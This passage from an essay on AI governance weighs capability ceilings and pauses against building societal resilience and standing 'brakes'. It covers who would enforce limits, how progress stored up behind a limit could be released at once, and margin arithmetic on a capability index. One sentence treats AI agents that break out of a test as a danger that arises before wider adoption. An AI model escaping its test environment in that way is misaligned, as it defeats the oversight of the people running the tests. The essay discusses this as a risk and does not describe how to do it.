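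This order of events makes it hard to keep a margin. At the recent trend of 14 points a year, the frontier would gain 42 to 70 points on the Epoch index in that time. In the running example, today's best model is only 16 points below the estimated threshold, so the most important negotiations would begin after the frontier had passed it. A country that is falling further behind also has good reason to suspect that any limit is meant to keep it behind.

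American voters are closer to the advocates of a slowdown than to Trump. Rodriguez reports that two thirds of them, across the political spectrum, think AI is moving too fast. A politician could win support for slowing down, but voters might not accept a ceiling that delayed a cancer treatment or let a rival country catch up.

### Who would hold the power to stop

A limit gives power to whoever sets it, and the companies asking for one have commercial interests. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, said that Amodei's proposal smacked of "regulatory capture", in which established firms obtain rules that hold back newer rivals. Unlike Sacks, Karpf (2026) wants AI companies regulated, but in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* he objects to letting the industry police itself and notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

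The charge that safety rules benefit the leading AI companies fits some rules better than others. Expensive audits favour large firms that can afford them. A ceiling on capability hurts the leaders most, because they have to stop advancing while others catch up, so there is less reason to worry that Anthropic or OpenAI would gain from one. But the United States would also lose much of its lead, and Carlsmith criticises safety advocates for refusing to admit that this could help authoritarian governments.

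Carlsmith worries more about the institutions that would enforce an international limit. Within a country, a regulator can approve products without making them, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does with aircraft. No such neutral body exists between great powers, so enforcement might fall to a single international project or to one country with overwhelming military strength. Finding every secret research group would also require surveillance that he calls extremely scary. Bostrom adds that an exemption for national security could move AI from civilian companies into military programmes, where the public sees less and the risk of a coup is greater.

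Leaving AI unrestricted concentrates power too. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, point out that companies already use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. If progress sped up, the same delay would put a company much further ahead of everyone else, while a ceiling on capabilities would keep that gap small.

Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, requiring them to publish what they do, and making their powers expire unless governments renew them. These checks seem more useful against gradual abuse than against a government that already controls the inspectors and the best AI. Aguirre's chapter proposes that governments collect part of the wealth that AI produces below the limit as tax and invest it in AI companies on behalf of the public.

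A fixed number is also harder to abuse than case-by-case approval, because an official who can only check whether a training run exceeds 10²⁴ FLOP has little opportunity to favour a friend. However, a fixed number is rigid. According to *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, there is a considerable chance that any pause would turn into a lasting ban. Governments could reduce that chance by writing the conditions for lifting the limit into the original agreement, although they would have to trust each other to apply them.

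### Progress stored up behind a limit

A limit with an expiry date has the same problem as a leaky ceiling, because developers use years of stored-up methods all at once when the limit ends. Chips can also accumulate. Bostrom adds that people would have missed the chance to get used to systems of intermediate strength. In an extreme case, the limit might last until dangerous models could run on ordinary consumer hardware, when nobody could control them.

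The margin can allow for this. Suppose a ceiling lasts *T* years, and research and chip-making together continue at a fraction *f* of their normal pace. On the Epoch index, the progress stored up is roughly

14 × *T* × *f* points.

If the ceiling lasts five years and work continues at half speed, the stored progress is 35 points. Adding that to the earlier margin of 25 points gives a margin of 60 and lowers the action level from 165 to 130. If governments hold the work to a tenth of its normal pace, the stored progress is only 7 points and the action level is 158. Today's frontier, at 174 points, is above both levels. If a ceiling set there collapsed after five years, the frontier would rise to 209 points in the first case, above the assumed threshold of 190, and to 181 in the second, below it.

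Governments could avoid the jump if they ended the limit deliberately, because they could raise it in small steps and stop again if something went wrong. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that AI should move slowly through the range of capabilities in which efforts to reduce risk achieve the most. A pause that starts well before that range and ends just as AI enters it would do the opposite. For a limit below AGI, this means that the most dangerous moment may be the day it is lifted, and the institutions that enforced it would have to keep operating afterwards.

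Stored-up progress is a stronger objection to a badly designed ceiling than to ceilings in general. Without any limit, developers would have made the same advances sooner. Carlsmith also expects research on algorithms to slow if fewer people work on it with less computing power for experiments.

### Resilience, and brakes that nobody has to use yet

Governments could also make society better able to withstand what AI does, instead of limiting what it can do. Fist and Khan want the United States to invest in this kind of resilience so that new AI capabilities do less damage. They also think progress on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, might not carry over to messier work.

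The case for putting resilience ahead of capability limits is strongest if organisations absorb AI slowly. People would then lose less from a capability ceiling than Bostrom fears, because hospitals and companies would spend years learning to use the models they already have. The ceiling would also be less urgent. But some dangers don't depend on adoption. An AI that does research inside one company, or agents that break out of a test, can cause harm before any other organisation has changed how it works.

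Resilience also works better against some threats than others. Fist and Khan note that defenders can use a new model to find and fix software flaws before attackers get access to the model. Defenders have no comparable head start against an engineered virus, because protective equipment and vaccines take far longer to distribute than a software update. Resilience could limit the damage from a permanent loss of control only if people still had the power to use it.

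Resilience and a ceiling can support each other. Fist and Khan propose that if governments ever have to slow automated AI research, they should restrict only the activities that carry severe risks, and encourage companies to move people and computing power to defence, safety research and useful applications. They want governments to prepare for this now, starting with measures that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be small. More than 1,300 employees of American AI companies have asked the government in an open letter to support work on the necessary tools.

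Carlsmith makes a similar argument for "building the brakes". He asks opponents of restraint what they would do if evidence showed that humanity would not survive without it. Someone who admits that this could happen but refuses to create any means of stopping is, in effect, planning to die if it does. As with Barnett and Scher's "off switch", governments need not agree on the danger before building the brakes, and political will may change quickly once AI affects people's lives more directly. He cites the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people, to show what countries can do when they take a threat seriously.

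He does not think brakes replace safety research, and he accepts that the costs could one day outweigh the benefits even if some danger remained. His position is therefore weaker than the safe-margin principle, which specifies where to stop as well as how. But he also has a reply to people who dismiss an agreement as unrealistic. In a stag hunt, a government makes its rival less likely to stop by announcing that the rival never will, and it gives the rival a reason to stop by visibly preparing to stop itself.

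Fist and Khan expect that if no one prepares before a crisis, frightened voters will demand action and politicians might respond with hasty or draconian rules. They give the example of a recent proposal to ban AI data centres, which would slow AI research but also block the computing power that hospitals, laboratories and businesses need to use existing models.
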